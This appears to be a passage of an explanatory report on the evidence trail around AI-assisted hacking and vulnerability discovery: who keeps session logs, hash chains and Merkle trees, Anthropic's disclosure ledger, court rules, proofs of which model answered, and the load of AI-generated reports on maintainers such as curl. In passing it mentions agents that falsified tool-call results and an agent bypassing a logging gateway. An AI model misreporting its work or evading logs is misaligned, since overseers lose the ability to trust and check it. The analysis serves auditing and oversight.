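Suppose the owner of the testing firm uses its approved account to break into a shop's payment provider and steal from it. If Anthropic holds the logs, a reviewer can read the flagged session, and the police can ask Anthropic for it without the owner finding out. Under EFS, the software sends the Safety Case to the firm, so the owner learns that the monitor flagged the session and gets the identifiers of the transcripts that prove the crime. Deleting them would break the 30-day rule, but that rule is unlikely to deter someone who is already committing a crime.

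This is the most serious objection to customer custody, but its strength depends on who the customers are. Both companies limit these arrangements to eligible organisations, and in a large bank the security team that reads the alerts is rarely the one misusing the model. If an employee misuses the model, someone steals a key or an agent exceeds its task, the bank has good reason to investigate. In a firm of four, the alert may well go to the person whose activity triggered it.

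Even an honest company has mixed motives when its agent has attacked somebody else. Its lawyers may advise it to share as little as possible, because the transcripts could establish its liability. The victim can't see them without going to court. Anthropic asks the customer to report on its own case and can't check the report against the transcripts.

The alert still has some value as evidence. Suppose Anthropic's system flagged the firm's account for cyber misuse at 09:20 on 9 May and sent the customer a notice, and the attack continued until 20 May. The alert would prove that the firm was warned eleven days before the attack ended. It could justify suspending the account, and a matching time in the payment provider's logs would connect the account with the break-in. It might also help the police persuade a judge to let them search the firm's storage.

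The alert couldn't prove what the owner asked for, what the agent did or whether the software was right. False alarms are a serious problem because misuse is rare. Brown and colleagues' test, with its 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, gives a rough idea of the scale. If their monitor flagged harmful conversations at the rate at which it caught attacks (0.658), and harmless ones at its rate of false refusals (0.0147), the share of its flags that were correct would be:

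0.658 ÷ (0.658 + 100 × 0.0147) ≈ 0.31

About seven in ten flags would therefore concern innocent customers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems may do much better, but neither company's announcement includes an error rate. A court would need one before it could give the alert much weight.

An alert would prove more if the developer also kept the times, the tools used and the network addresses contacted, which reveal far less than the full text. The developer could also keep a hash of each transcript, so that a customer couldn't later pass off an altered one as the original or deny that a missing one had existed. The addresses would still show which clients the testers were working for.

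### Custodians and escrowed keys

A third party could hold the logs so that neither the suspect nor the developer controlled them. The cloud companies already come close to this, particularly where they run the EFS scan themselves. Their storage services can also protect files from the customer. Amazon's, for example, has a setting that prevents even the account's owner from deleting a file before a chosen date. Anthropic's announcement doesn't require customers to use such a lock, and a lock alone would be insufficient, because a customer who controls the encryption key can destroy it and make the files unreadable.

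An escrowed key would solve that problem. A custodian would hold a copy of the customer's key and release it only under agreed conditions, such as a court order. To avoid trusting the custodian completely, the parties could split the copy, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. The parties choose a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x. The customer gets the point (1, 10), the custodian (2, 13) and the developer (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point doesn't, because lines through it can cross the axis at any value. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key.

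The customer would also keep the whole key for daily work. If the customer refused to cooperate after an attack, the custodian and the developer could combine their shares of the key and read the files. This works only if the customer encrypts the files with the escrowed key. The scanning software can check that, because it has to decrypt the files anyway. The developer could stop serving a customer whose files didn't open with the escrowed key.

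OpenAI and Anthropic don't include escrow in their announcements, and ordinary customers would have good reasons to reject it. Two outside parties could read a law firm's files if they colluded, and customers would have to trust an extra vendor, which banks wanted to avoid. Outside safety assessors don't currently keep customers' evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, gives METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on-site access to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring systems, so they could test whether the scanner misses attacks.

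Escrow makes more sense for the few accounts that may use a model to write exploits. Anthropic's cap on users in its highest cyber tier would keep the volume of logs small, and the work rarely involves legal advice or medical records. A copy locked with a split key and kept for 180 days would leave the testers in control of their logs until someone had grounds to open them. The testing firm would need its clients' consent, however, because the logs would describe the clients' unfixed vulnerabilities.

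## Showing that records have not been altered

A lock on the testers' log would stop them from deleting it, but it wouldn't prove that nobody had edited it before the lock was applied. For the shop's server log, the administrator took one hash of the whole file and the investigator later checked the file against it. That works for a finished file, but a log that gains thousands of entries a day needs a hash that is updated as entries are added.

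### Chaining the entries together

The usual method is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)

Here H is the hash function and h_0 is an agreed starting value, such as 0. To follow a chain by hand, we can use a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the order number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. Suppose an agent opens orders 10457, 10458 and 10459, and somebody later changes the second entry to 10460 to hide that the agent saw a stranger's order.

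| Entry | Original order | Original hash | Order after the edit | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10457 | 0 + 10457 → 457 | 10457 | 457 |
| 2 | 10458 | 3199 + 10458 → 657 | 10460 | 3199 + 10460 → 659 |
| 3 | 10459 | 4599 + 10459 → 058 | 10459 | 4613 + 10459 → 072 |

Nobody edited the third entry, but its hash changed from 058 to 072. Anyone who wrote down the last hash can therefore detect a change to any earlier entry. The toy function is weak, since changing the second entry to 11458 would leave its hash at 657. With a standard function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to change an entry without changing its hash.

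Even so, whoever keeps the log can edit an entry and recompute every later hash, leaving no visible break in the chain. They can also delete the most recent entries, because a chain that stops at entry 2 looks as valid as one that stops at entry 3. Somebody else can detect either change if they already hold the latest hash.

### Proving that one entry is in the log

To check one entry against the end of a hash chain, an investigator has to recompute every later hash, which requires the text of the later entries. If the testers wanted to prove in court what their agent did for one client, they might have to disclose their work for other clients.

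A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, avoids this. The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. With four entries A, B, C and D:

h_AB = H(h_A, h_B)
h_CD = H(h_C, h_D)
root = H(h_AB, h_CD)

To prove that C is in the log, the testers hand over C, h_D and h_AB. The court's expert hashes C, combines the hash with h_D to get h_CD, combines that with h_AB, and compares the result with the root. A, B and D stay private.

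Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Anthropic's public list of hashed vulnerability findings had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. A tree over that list would need proofs of up to 13 hashes, since 7,349 is between 2¹² (4,096) and 2¹³ (8,192). The 1,000 agents in the storage estimate, each taking 500 steps a day, would produce about 183 million entries a year. A proof for any one entry would need 28 hashes, which is less than a kilobyte with SHA-256.

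A similar proof can show that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order, followed by the new ones.

### Timestamps and witnesses

A developer can get outside evidence of a log's age from a timestamping authority. It sends the authority only the log's root hash, not the log itself, and the authority adds the time and signs both. Anyone can check the signature with the authority's public key. In the European Union, a timestamp from an officially qualified provider carries a legal presumption that its date is accurate.

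A timestamp proves that a log existed by a certain time, but not that it was the only version. A developer could keep two logs of the same day, get timestamps for both, and later produce whichever suited it. An outside witness can prevent this by receiving every root in order and signing each one only after checking that its tree extends the previous tree.

Certificate Transparency is the best working precedent. Websites identify themselves to browsers with certificates issued by companies called certificate authorities. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued false certificates for google.com and other sites. The owners of those sites had no list of issued certificates to check. Google's engineers responded by designing public logs, each a Merkle tree, to which authorities submit the certificates they issue. The log returns a signed promise to include the certificate,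 typically within 24 hours. In September 2015 Google used these logs to discover that Symantec, another authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission.

The hashes make these logs hard to alter unnoticed, but authorities submit their certificates because browsers require it. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new public certificates that lack the signed promises. An AI developer could impose a similar requirement by having the gateway that carries out an agent's commands refuse any command without a signed receipt from the log. An agent with a way around the gateway could still act without leaving an entry.

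Testers' sessions, unlike certificates, are not public. But a developer can publish a daily root without publishing any entries, and the root reveals practically nothing about the text it was computed from.

### Anthropic's disclosure ledger

A commitment is a hash that someone publishes now so that others can check that a text revealed later has not changed. Commitments suit vulnerabilities because the finder wants credit for a discovery that it can't yet describe publicly. Anthropic (2026) keeps a ledger on its dashboard with one SHA-3-512 hash for each finding that it has reported or plans to report, and the details are published in stages.

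| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before the maintainer hears of the flaw | The hash and the commitment date |
| After the report | Also the status, discovery date and severity ratings |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, the project, the type of flaw and the text behind the hash |
| If Anthropic withdraws the finding before revealing it | The hash and the commitment date, struck through |

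One revealed entry concerns c-blosc2, a data compression library. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BH289AV8 · c-blosc2* (2026) includes the text that was hashed, so a reader can compute its SHA-3-512 hash and compare it with the ledger. Six of the text's 15 fields are empty, including those for the location of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. The description is one sentence about a missing size check in a named component. Anthropic can prove that it committed to that sentence, but not that it knew how to trigger the flaw.

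The maintainer received the report on 27 March and released a patch the same day. Anthropic dates the commitment 9 April, so the commitment can't show what the company knew before the patch. Anthropic also warns that commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. The ledger went online on 22 May, so if a hash first appeared there, readers have only Anthropic's word for an April date.

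Outsiders can build better evidence by saving copies. The day after Anthropic's dashboard appeared, Coopersmith (2026) posted its headline count to a public mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic now publishes a checksum, a hash of all the data in each snapshot, but it is on the same website as the data, so anyone able to rewrite one could rewrite the other. Quoting the checksum in a mailing list message would be an easy way to preserve it in an archive that Anthropic doesn't control.

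In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), of the security data company VulnCheck, found that the public reveal dates didn't match the days when details appeared. Garrity explained that Anthropic had updated the ledger only in two large batches by about the start of September. Someone with saved copies of the ledger could correct those dates.

Withdrawn entries are harder to check. Anthropic promises in *About this dashboard* (2026) never to remove a hash, but editing a finding's details creates a new hash and withdraws the old one. Until the details are revealed, outsiders can't tell whether an entry was withdrawn because of an edit or because it was a false alarm. Of the 2,736 entries Garrity counted, Anthropic had withdrawn 245, or 9 percent. Keeping every hash on the list guards against a known trick, in which someone commits to many guesses and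 reveals only the correct ones, because anyone can count the entries that remain unexplained.

### Why a commitment needs a random value

Hashing hides a text well only if the text is hard to guess, as the five-digit order numbers showed. Suppose a finder hashed only the project's name, the type of flaw and its severity. With 10,000 projects, 50 types and four severities, there would be 2 million possible texts, and a laptop could hash them all in seconds. An attacker who found the match would learn that the parcel add-on had an unfixed flaw in its access checks.

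The finder can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it, and publishing the value with the text at the end. An attacker would then have to guess the random value too. The finder still can't claim later to have written a different text, because that would require finding another text and random value with the same hash.

Anthropic's ledger doesn't appear to add a random value to the document it hashes. None of the fields Anthropic lists for that document is random, and the c-blosc2 text doesn't contain a random value either. The finding's identifier may unintentionally make the document harder to guess. If Anthropic chose the identifier's last eight characters at random from 32 letters and digits, there would be 32⁸, or about 1.1 trillion, possibilities. An attacker who had guessed everything else could try them all in about 18 minutes at a billion hashes a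 second.

The practical risk is probably low, because the document also contains a creation time to the second and sentences of free text, which would be difficult to guess. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it generates identifiers, and a proper random value would add only a few dozen characters to each document.

### Unchanged, complete and true

If an outsider has held a record's hash since May, they can use it to check that the record hasn't changed since then, but not that the record is complete. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the company listed every flaw it reported, or whether a hash represents a real finding if the company never reveals what was hashed. Deleting an entry from the middle of a hash chain breaks the chain, but never logging an event does not.

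Hashes also don't show whether a record is true. A hash chain over the tool calls that OpenAI's agents falsified would have preserved the false results intact. Evidence that a record is true has to come from another source, such as a network log that the agent can't write to or a security firm that reproduces the flaw.

The ledger has already had errors that no hash could catch. Garrity noticed that the dashboard showed 421 patched findings while the ledger listed 202, and suspected that nobody had reviewed the data closely. In November, Anthropic lowered several of its totals because many reported findings had valid hashes but duplicated its other findings.

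### What courts ask of electronic records

In American federal courts, the party that offers a log must first authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that the log is what the party claims. The judge then decides whether other rules exclude it, and the jury decides how much to believe it.

Two provisions of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since December 2017, make authentication easier. Rule 902(13) covers a record generated by an electronic process or system, if the system produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file, if a process of digital identification, usually a comparison of hashes, confirms the copy. In both cases a qualified person can sign a certificate instead of testifying, and the other side must get written notice and a fair chance to challenge it.

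For the testers' break-in, an engineer at the developer could certify under 902(13) that the logging system recorded requests accurately. The investigator who copied the shop's disk could certify under 902(14) that the copy matched the original. The rules don't require a hash chain or an outside witness, though either would make the certificate harder to challenge. Neither certificate would prove who sent the requests, so the defence could still argue that someone had stolen the account.

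Rule 902(13) builds on an older rule, 901(b)(9), about which there has been some doubt. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate evidence by describing a system and showing that it produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, in the *Texas Law Review*, discusses the objection that this confuses authenticity with reliability. In an October 2025 memo, the rules committee's reporter cautioned that repealing the rule could have unintended consequences for simple machine-generated evidence, which presumably includes ordinary server logs.

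The main current proposal, Rule 707, concerns AI output that resembles an expert's opinion. In the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Judge Furman, who chairs the committee, explains that a party could avoid the reliability test for experts by offering the output without an expert witness. The hearsay rule probably wouldn't help, since its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

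The redraft of May 2026 would require the party to show that the evidence helps the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system produced the evidence, and a court could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances. The redraft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set.

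A log of times and network addresses would probably fall outside this rule, because it contains no opinions. A misuse alert is different, because "this session was an attack" is the kind of conclusion an expert would draw. If the rule took effect, a developer offering an alert as evidence would need someone who could explain the classifier, and would probably also need to provide an error rate. The same would apply to AI agents' summary of thousands of transcripts.

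The rule won't take effect soon, so for now judges have to apply the existing rules. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee above Furman's sent it back for more study in June, along with the separate problem of deepfakes. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that a small conference on the draft is planned for autumn 2026 and that the American Bar Association objects to the rule as redundant. The American Civil Liberties Union, however, told the committee that courts already face AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away.

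### Which model produced an answer

Logs usually name the model that answered each request, but that entry is only the developer's claim. The answer itself is poor evidence of which model wrote it, because a cheaper model can write a convincing reply. A developer may also change what its model does without telling the user. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, Anthropic's June 2026 documentation for Fable described a classifier that would silently degrade the model's behaviour when customers used it to develop advanced language models. Anthropic later reversed this policy.

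In early November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype that attaches a mathematical proof to a model's answer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes the company suggesting that these proofs could serve customers, auditors and regulators. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, much like an entry in the disclosure ledger. After the model answers, the provider generates a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the prompt. Anyone with the commitment, prompt, answer and proof can check the proof without seeing the weights.

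Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports tests of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. One H100, a high-end AI chip, handles about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads. Generating proofs took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

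This is a large improvement. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) reported that the best comparable methods were thousands of times slower than running the model. An earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At FlashProve's rate, the same text would take about nine seconds, though the two systems may have run on different hardware.

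Proving complete logs still takes too much compute and storage. The 1,000 agents in the storage estimate produce 2.5 billion tokens a day. Proving each token once would keep about 263 chips busy around the clock and add about 46 TB of proofs to each day's 10 GB of text. FlashProve also can't handle runs this long, because it is limited to 1,024 tokens of context and a single agent's run in that example has 2.5 million.

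The proofs also cover an unusual way of running the model. FlashProve uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the likeliest next token, while most services use floating-point arithmetic and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's choices at every position. A failed check on an ordinary answer would therefore not prove that the provider had swapped the model. A looser check tolerates these differences but gives a weaker guarantee. Anthropic hasn't announced any use of FlashProve in its commercial services.

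A provider could reduce the computation needed by proving only a random sample of answers. If it used the wrong model for one answer in 100, and an auditor demanded proofs for 300 random answers, the chance of catching at least one substitution would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The auditor would have to choose the sample after the provider had committed to its log, or the provider could use the right model only for the sampled answers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies sampling inside a single answer. The provider commits to the model's intermediate calculations with a Merkle tree and reveals a few that the checker picks at random. This takes much less computation than a full proof but leaves some chance that a substitution goes unnoticed.

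Remote attestation could also let customers check a scanning program. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, applies it to the code on AI chips. Attestation requires less extra computation than a proof, but the customer has to trust the chip's maker.

Anthropic already uses a simpler measure. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the company now signs all internal token traffic to detect changes to the text as it passes between machines. This has revealed one rare and harmless fault. The company also has a prototype that checks whether answers from its live service come from a specific set of weights. These measures could help Anthropic detect an intruder or a dishonest employee, but they don't let a customer or a court check Anthropic.

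Even a perfect proof of this kind would show only that the model wrote the text, not that the text is true.

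## Checking a vulnerability before reporting it

A model's claim that a program has a vulnerability may be false, so somebody has to check it. Anthropic counts every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis from its Claude models as a candidate, before anyone has examined it. A candidate may turn out to be a harmless crash, faulty code that an attacker can't reach, or a bug that the maintainers have already fixed. If the reporter doesn't check, the maintainers have to, and many of them are volunteers.

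### From a candidate to a usable report

Suppose the four testers' model flags a possible flaw that lets customers read each other's orders in shops that use the parcel add-on. The testers start by reproducing the flaw on an exact build and recording the add-on version, the shop software version and the settings. A version number alone can mislead. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) gives examples from PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. A flaw that appears when PHP runs inside the web server may not appear when it runs as a separate service, and a server can keep running old code after its owner installs a patch. According to OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company's reports typically list the affected versions and include steps to reproduce the flaw or a working proof where possible.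 Where feasible, OpenAI adds a Docker image, a packaged copy of the software that the maintainer can run.

The testers also need to know that their test detects the flaw and nothing else. Syed and Khan's strictest check combines three results, which for the add-on would look like this:

| Test | What the testers do | Result if the flaw is real |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable version (V) | Customer A opens customer B's order | Alarm, because A sees B's address |
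| Harmless control (N) | Customer A opens her own order | No alarm |
| Repaired version (F) | Customer A opens customer B's order | No alarm, because the shop refuses |

In symbols, D = V ∧ ¬N ∧ ¬F, where D means that the demonstration succeeds, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". If the testers' script raised the alarm whenever an order page opened, it would also do so in the control, and the testers would know that the alarm proved nothing. If nobody has written a repaired version yet, which is often the case, Syed and Khan still allow a private report to the vendor, but they may demand stronger evidence before publication.

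The testers then look for duplicates in the add-on's advisories, its recent code changes and their own earlier reports. Anthropic also checks for existing fixes before it writes to maintainers. Even so, Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found several entries whose patch seemed to be older than the report. He also recalls that another finder, AISLE, had provided a fix for an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. Some duplicates are unavoidable, because nobody can search for flaws that other people have reported privately.

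To rate the severity, the testers consider what an attacker would gain and what the attack requires. Here the attacker gains every customer's address and needs only an ordinary account. If the project has a threat model, which describes the attacks the software is meant to withstand, the testers should read that too. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes scans that start from each project's threat model, so that the AI doesn't report documented design decisions as flaws.

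Before the report goes out, someone who didn't write it should repeat the steps. At OpenAI, a security engineer reviews every finding from an automated system, and a second engineer reviews every finding from an engineer. The testers can attach a patch, but they have to test it too. The third row of the table shows whether the patch fixes the vulnerability, and the add-on's ordinary tests show whether it locks shopkeepers out of their own orders.

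The working proof is the most dangerous part of the report, so the testers should write one that opens only one invented order on a test shop, and they should send it privately. OpenAI avoids public bug trackers by default and limits which staff can access the mailing list it uses for disclosures. Anthropic puts only a hash of the proof in the document behind each ledger entry, so it can publish that document later without publishing the exploit.

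### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic's dashboard shows how many candidates get through these steps. It covers open-source flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The May counts come from a copy of the dashboard's first version, and the November counts from Anthropic's current page.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Share in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | |
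| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after the firms' review | 467 | 1,862 | 31% of those confirmed |
| Reported directly by Anthropic | 1,129 | 3,225 | |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 1,451 | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 12% of those reported |

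The 94.2 percent is the share of reviewed candidates that the firms judged to be real. It includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the project doesn't defend against that kind of attack. Anthropic counts these because it relies on the firms' verdicts, which come before the maintainer's. It calls the figure only a proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to appear.

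We also can't infer from the figure how many of the other candidates are real, because Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity flaws, so the firms didn't review a random sample. If doubtful crashes are more common among the 31,590 unreviewed candidates, a smaller share of them will be real.

Findings were waiting at three stages. About 28,365 candidates had been neither reviewed by the firms nor sent directly to a maintainer, assuming no candidate went through both routes. The firms had confirmed another 4,147 that had not been reported. Some of these may be duplicates, but Anthropic says it and its partners have confirmed many bugs that they lack the capacity to report. A further 4,458 flaws had been reported but had no known patch.

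Anthropic considers human review the limiting step in the process, and the change since May supports this. The models added 14,947 candidates while the firms reviewed 4,476, so the first queue grew by far the most. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to clear its backlog at its pace then. At the average pace from May to November, reporting the remaining 32,879 candidates would take about 4.2 years. Many of them will turn out to be false or duplicates and need no report, but somebody still has to examine them.

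Maintainers also seem to be falling behind. They had acknowledged 91 percent of reports in May but only 71 percent in November. The 12 percent patch rate is harder to interpret because many reports are recent, Anthropic can miss a fix that a project releases without an advisory, and some reports may not deserve a fix.

### Reports that skipped the outside review

In its disclosure policy, Anthropic commits to generally having a human researcher confirm a vulnerability before reporting it. But 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63 percent) went directly to maintainers without the firms checking them first, and Anthropic warns on the dashboard that these may contain false positives.

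Some maintainers reasonably ask for unchecked candidates. They know their own code, may be able to run a proof in minutes, and would rather hear of a flaw before an attacker finds it. In May Anthropic said it made all its direct reports, which it described as unvetted, because maintainers had asked for them. By November it had dropped the words "at their request" from the label and said such requests were only one of the circumstances in which it reports directly. Some maintainers therefore probably receive candidates that they didn't ask for and that no outside firm has checked.

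Anthropic says only that the direct reports lack "the same independent check", so its own staff may have reviewed some of them. If they did, the company should publish the number. The policy accurately describes 37 percent of the reports, and outsiders can't currently tell how well it describes the rest. If the direct reports were wrong as often as the candidates that the firms reviewed, about 186 of them would be false.

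Anthropic already labels reports that come from AI. It could also state in each one whether a person reproduced the flaw, who employed that person, and which version they tested. A volunteer with limited time could then decide which report to open first.

### How well the severity ratings hold up

Anthropic also compares Claude's severity ratings with the firms' ratings for 1,868 findings:

| Claude's rating | Findings | Firm agreed | Firm rated it lower | Firm rated it higher |
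|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) | 132 | – |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) | 35 | 14 |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) | 2 | 35 |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) | – | 7 |

The firms' ratings matched Claude's in 88 percent of cases overall, but the firms agreed with little more than half of Claude's critical ratings, which are the most likely to make a volunteer set aside all other work.

The comparison is also flattering because it covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic's broader figures from May show that, among the candidates Claude had rated high or critical and reviewers had checked, reviewers confirmed about nine in ten as real but only 62.4 percent as high or critical. In the November table, the share confirmed as high or critical is 96 percent. Claude's ratings may have improved, but most of the difference probably comes from leaving out candidates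 that reviewers rejected or downgraded.

Maintainers may be stricter still. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, enrolled in OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for finding flaws in open-source projects. On 5 November they received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

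Claude had therefore identified a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91 percent) but a vulnerability in only five (11 percent). Curl isn't typical, since its code has been checked unusually thoroughly and the project had recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability. But the example shows that a high rate of "real" findings can bring little benefit to security. A developer that publishes that rate should also publish the maintainers' verdicts.

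### The load on maintainers

Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its small team, wrote in *The pressure* (daniel.haxx.se, May 2026) that he spent almost all his days on the reports. They were arriving at more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and his wife had voiced concerns about his working hours for the first time.

Curl's difficulties began with false reports. Since April 2019, the project had paid more than $100,000 in rewards for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. More than 15 percent of submissions used to be real, but in 2025 the share fell below 5 percent. Stenberg blamed low-quality AI reports and people who exaggerated whatever they found. Curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026 and moved its reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling them, to GitHub. It moved back in March, partly because GitHub emailed the full text of each private report and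 the team couldn't turn this off, which is a poor way to handle proof of an unfixed flaw.

The workload remained after the false reports largely disappeared. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, says that the number of reports doubled again while the share of confirmed vulnerabilities returned to about 15 or 16 percent. Maintainers of dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, reported the same trend in an informal poll. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, the next curl release fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity. By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

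Expert help also creates work. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* mentions that an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code, in some kind of cooperation with OpenAI, and listed 22 issues. The curl project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

On 26 October curl changed its rules again. Reporters must now post low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities on the public issue tracker, and only high and critical ones stay private. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help to assess reports and check fixes. He admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws, but sees no way to avoid it. The team can't ignore minor flaws either, because a reporter can appeal and get a CVE identifier from someone else.

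This trade-off is reasonable for curl, whose last high-severity flaw before the May post dated from October 2023. It would be a bad rule for the parcel add-on, because anyone who read the public report could start copying addresses the same day.

Developers can reduce the load by agreeing on a pace. Anthropic promises to try to agree on a sustainable rate with a project before sending it large volumes of findings, except for flaws that attackers are already using. Curl had agreed to the scans, but the 45 reports arrived together. Stenberg entered them on the tracker over several days to spare his colleagues, and later wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

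An agreement to scan a project should therefore also set the number of reports per month and the lowest severity that the project wants to hear about. If the add-on's two volunteers could handle two reports a month, a batch of 45 would take them almost two years, so they would need the most severe ones first.

Money could raise the limit. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic has put $35 million in Claude credits toward organisations that help open-source maintainers. Credits may speed up checking and patch writing, but Stenberg asked for funding to pay more developers.

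### Tying approval to the evidence

A report can also change after a reviewer has approved it. Suppose a reviewer approves a private message to the add-on's maintainers about version 2.3. A week later, the testers find that version 2.4 behaves differently and, without the reviewer's agreement, add a stronger proof and copy in a mailing list.

Syed and Khan, computer scientists at the Islamic University in Madinah, propose a system called FedTrust-CVDv2 to prevent this. Each human approval covers one version of the evidence, identified by a hash, and specifies the action, the recipients, the exact text (also identified by a hash), the version of the rules and an expiry date. A material change to any of these cancels the approval. A program then checks each request to send or publish something and confirms that nobody has revoked the approval.

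The evidence includes tests by separate organisations, so one company can't run two agents and count them as two witnesses. AI systems may summarise evidence and draft patches but can't sign as a person. A private report to a vendor needs credible observations and a responsible human reviewer, while a public advisory needs several designated signers. Anthropic's direct reports would meet the standard for private reports only if a person at the company had reviewed them.

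To test the program, Syed and Khan wrote 27 kinds of request, one valid and 26 with a single deliberate error each, and made 25 copies of each kind with different identities. The program accepted all 25 valid requests and rejected all 650 invalid ones. They then removed one safeguard at a time, an exercise known as ablation. The program still accepted the 25 valid requests each time, but let some invalid ones through:

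| Safeguard removed | Invalid requests accepted, out of 650 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Separate organisations must test | 50 |
| Controls must come out clean | 75 |
| Approval must match the evidence | 25 |
| Approval must match the recipients | 25 |
| Approval must match the text | 25 |
| Revoked approvals must not count | 50 |

Each of these safeguards therefore prevents errors that the others don't. Without the check on recipients, for example, an approval to tell the maintainers would also have let the testers write to the mailing list. But the numbers don't show which safeguards matter most. Removing the controls let in 75 requests because Syed and Khan had written three kinds of error that only the controls catch, and the number would have been different if they had written one or five.

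The 650 rejections are also weaker evidence than they seem. The program follows fixed rules, so it gives the same answer to all 25 copies of an error, and the result amounts to 26 correct rejections. The test included only one kind of valid request, so it reveals almost nothing about how often the program would block a legitimate report, such as an urgent warning with incomplete evidence.

This was also not a field test, as Syed and Khan acknowledge. They wrote both the rules and the cases, and ran everything on local computers without real vulnerabilities, human reviewers or outside organisations. They also describe how the system could have handled PHP2Shell, an October 2026 case in which AI-assisted researchers found serious flaws in PHP and Amazon saw attempts to exploit them before the public announcement. PHP's maintainers didn't use the system, and Syed and Khan don't claim it would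 have prevented those attempts.

A proposed pilot on real cases would measure, among other things, reviewer time and the length of each stage. Reviewer time is the most important unknown. If every material change required a new approval, the extra work would fall on reviewers, who are already the bottleneck at Anthropic. A developer could get part of the benefit with less work by recording, for each report it sends, the reviewer's name, the build they tested, the recipients and a hash of the text.

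## Reporting to vendors and setting the disclosure deadline

After a reviewer approves a report, the developer sends it to the vendor and decides when to publish the flaw. Until recently, many finders gave vendors 90 days. In November 2026, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines because they think attackers are now more likely to find the same flaw while the vendor is still fixing it. OpenAI sets no deadline.

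### Three policies

| | Anthropic (reports from 1 January 2027) | Project Zero (since 13 November 2026) | OpenAI (policy of September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
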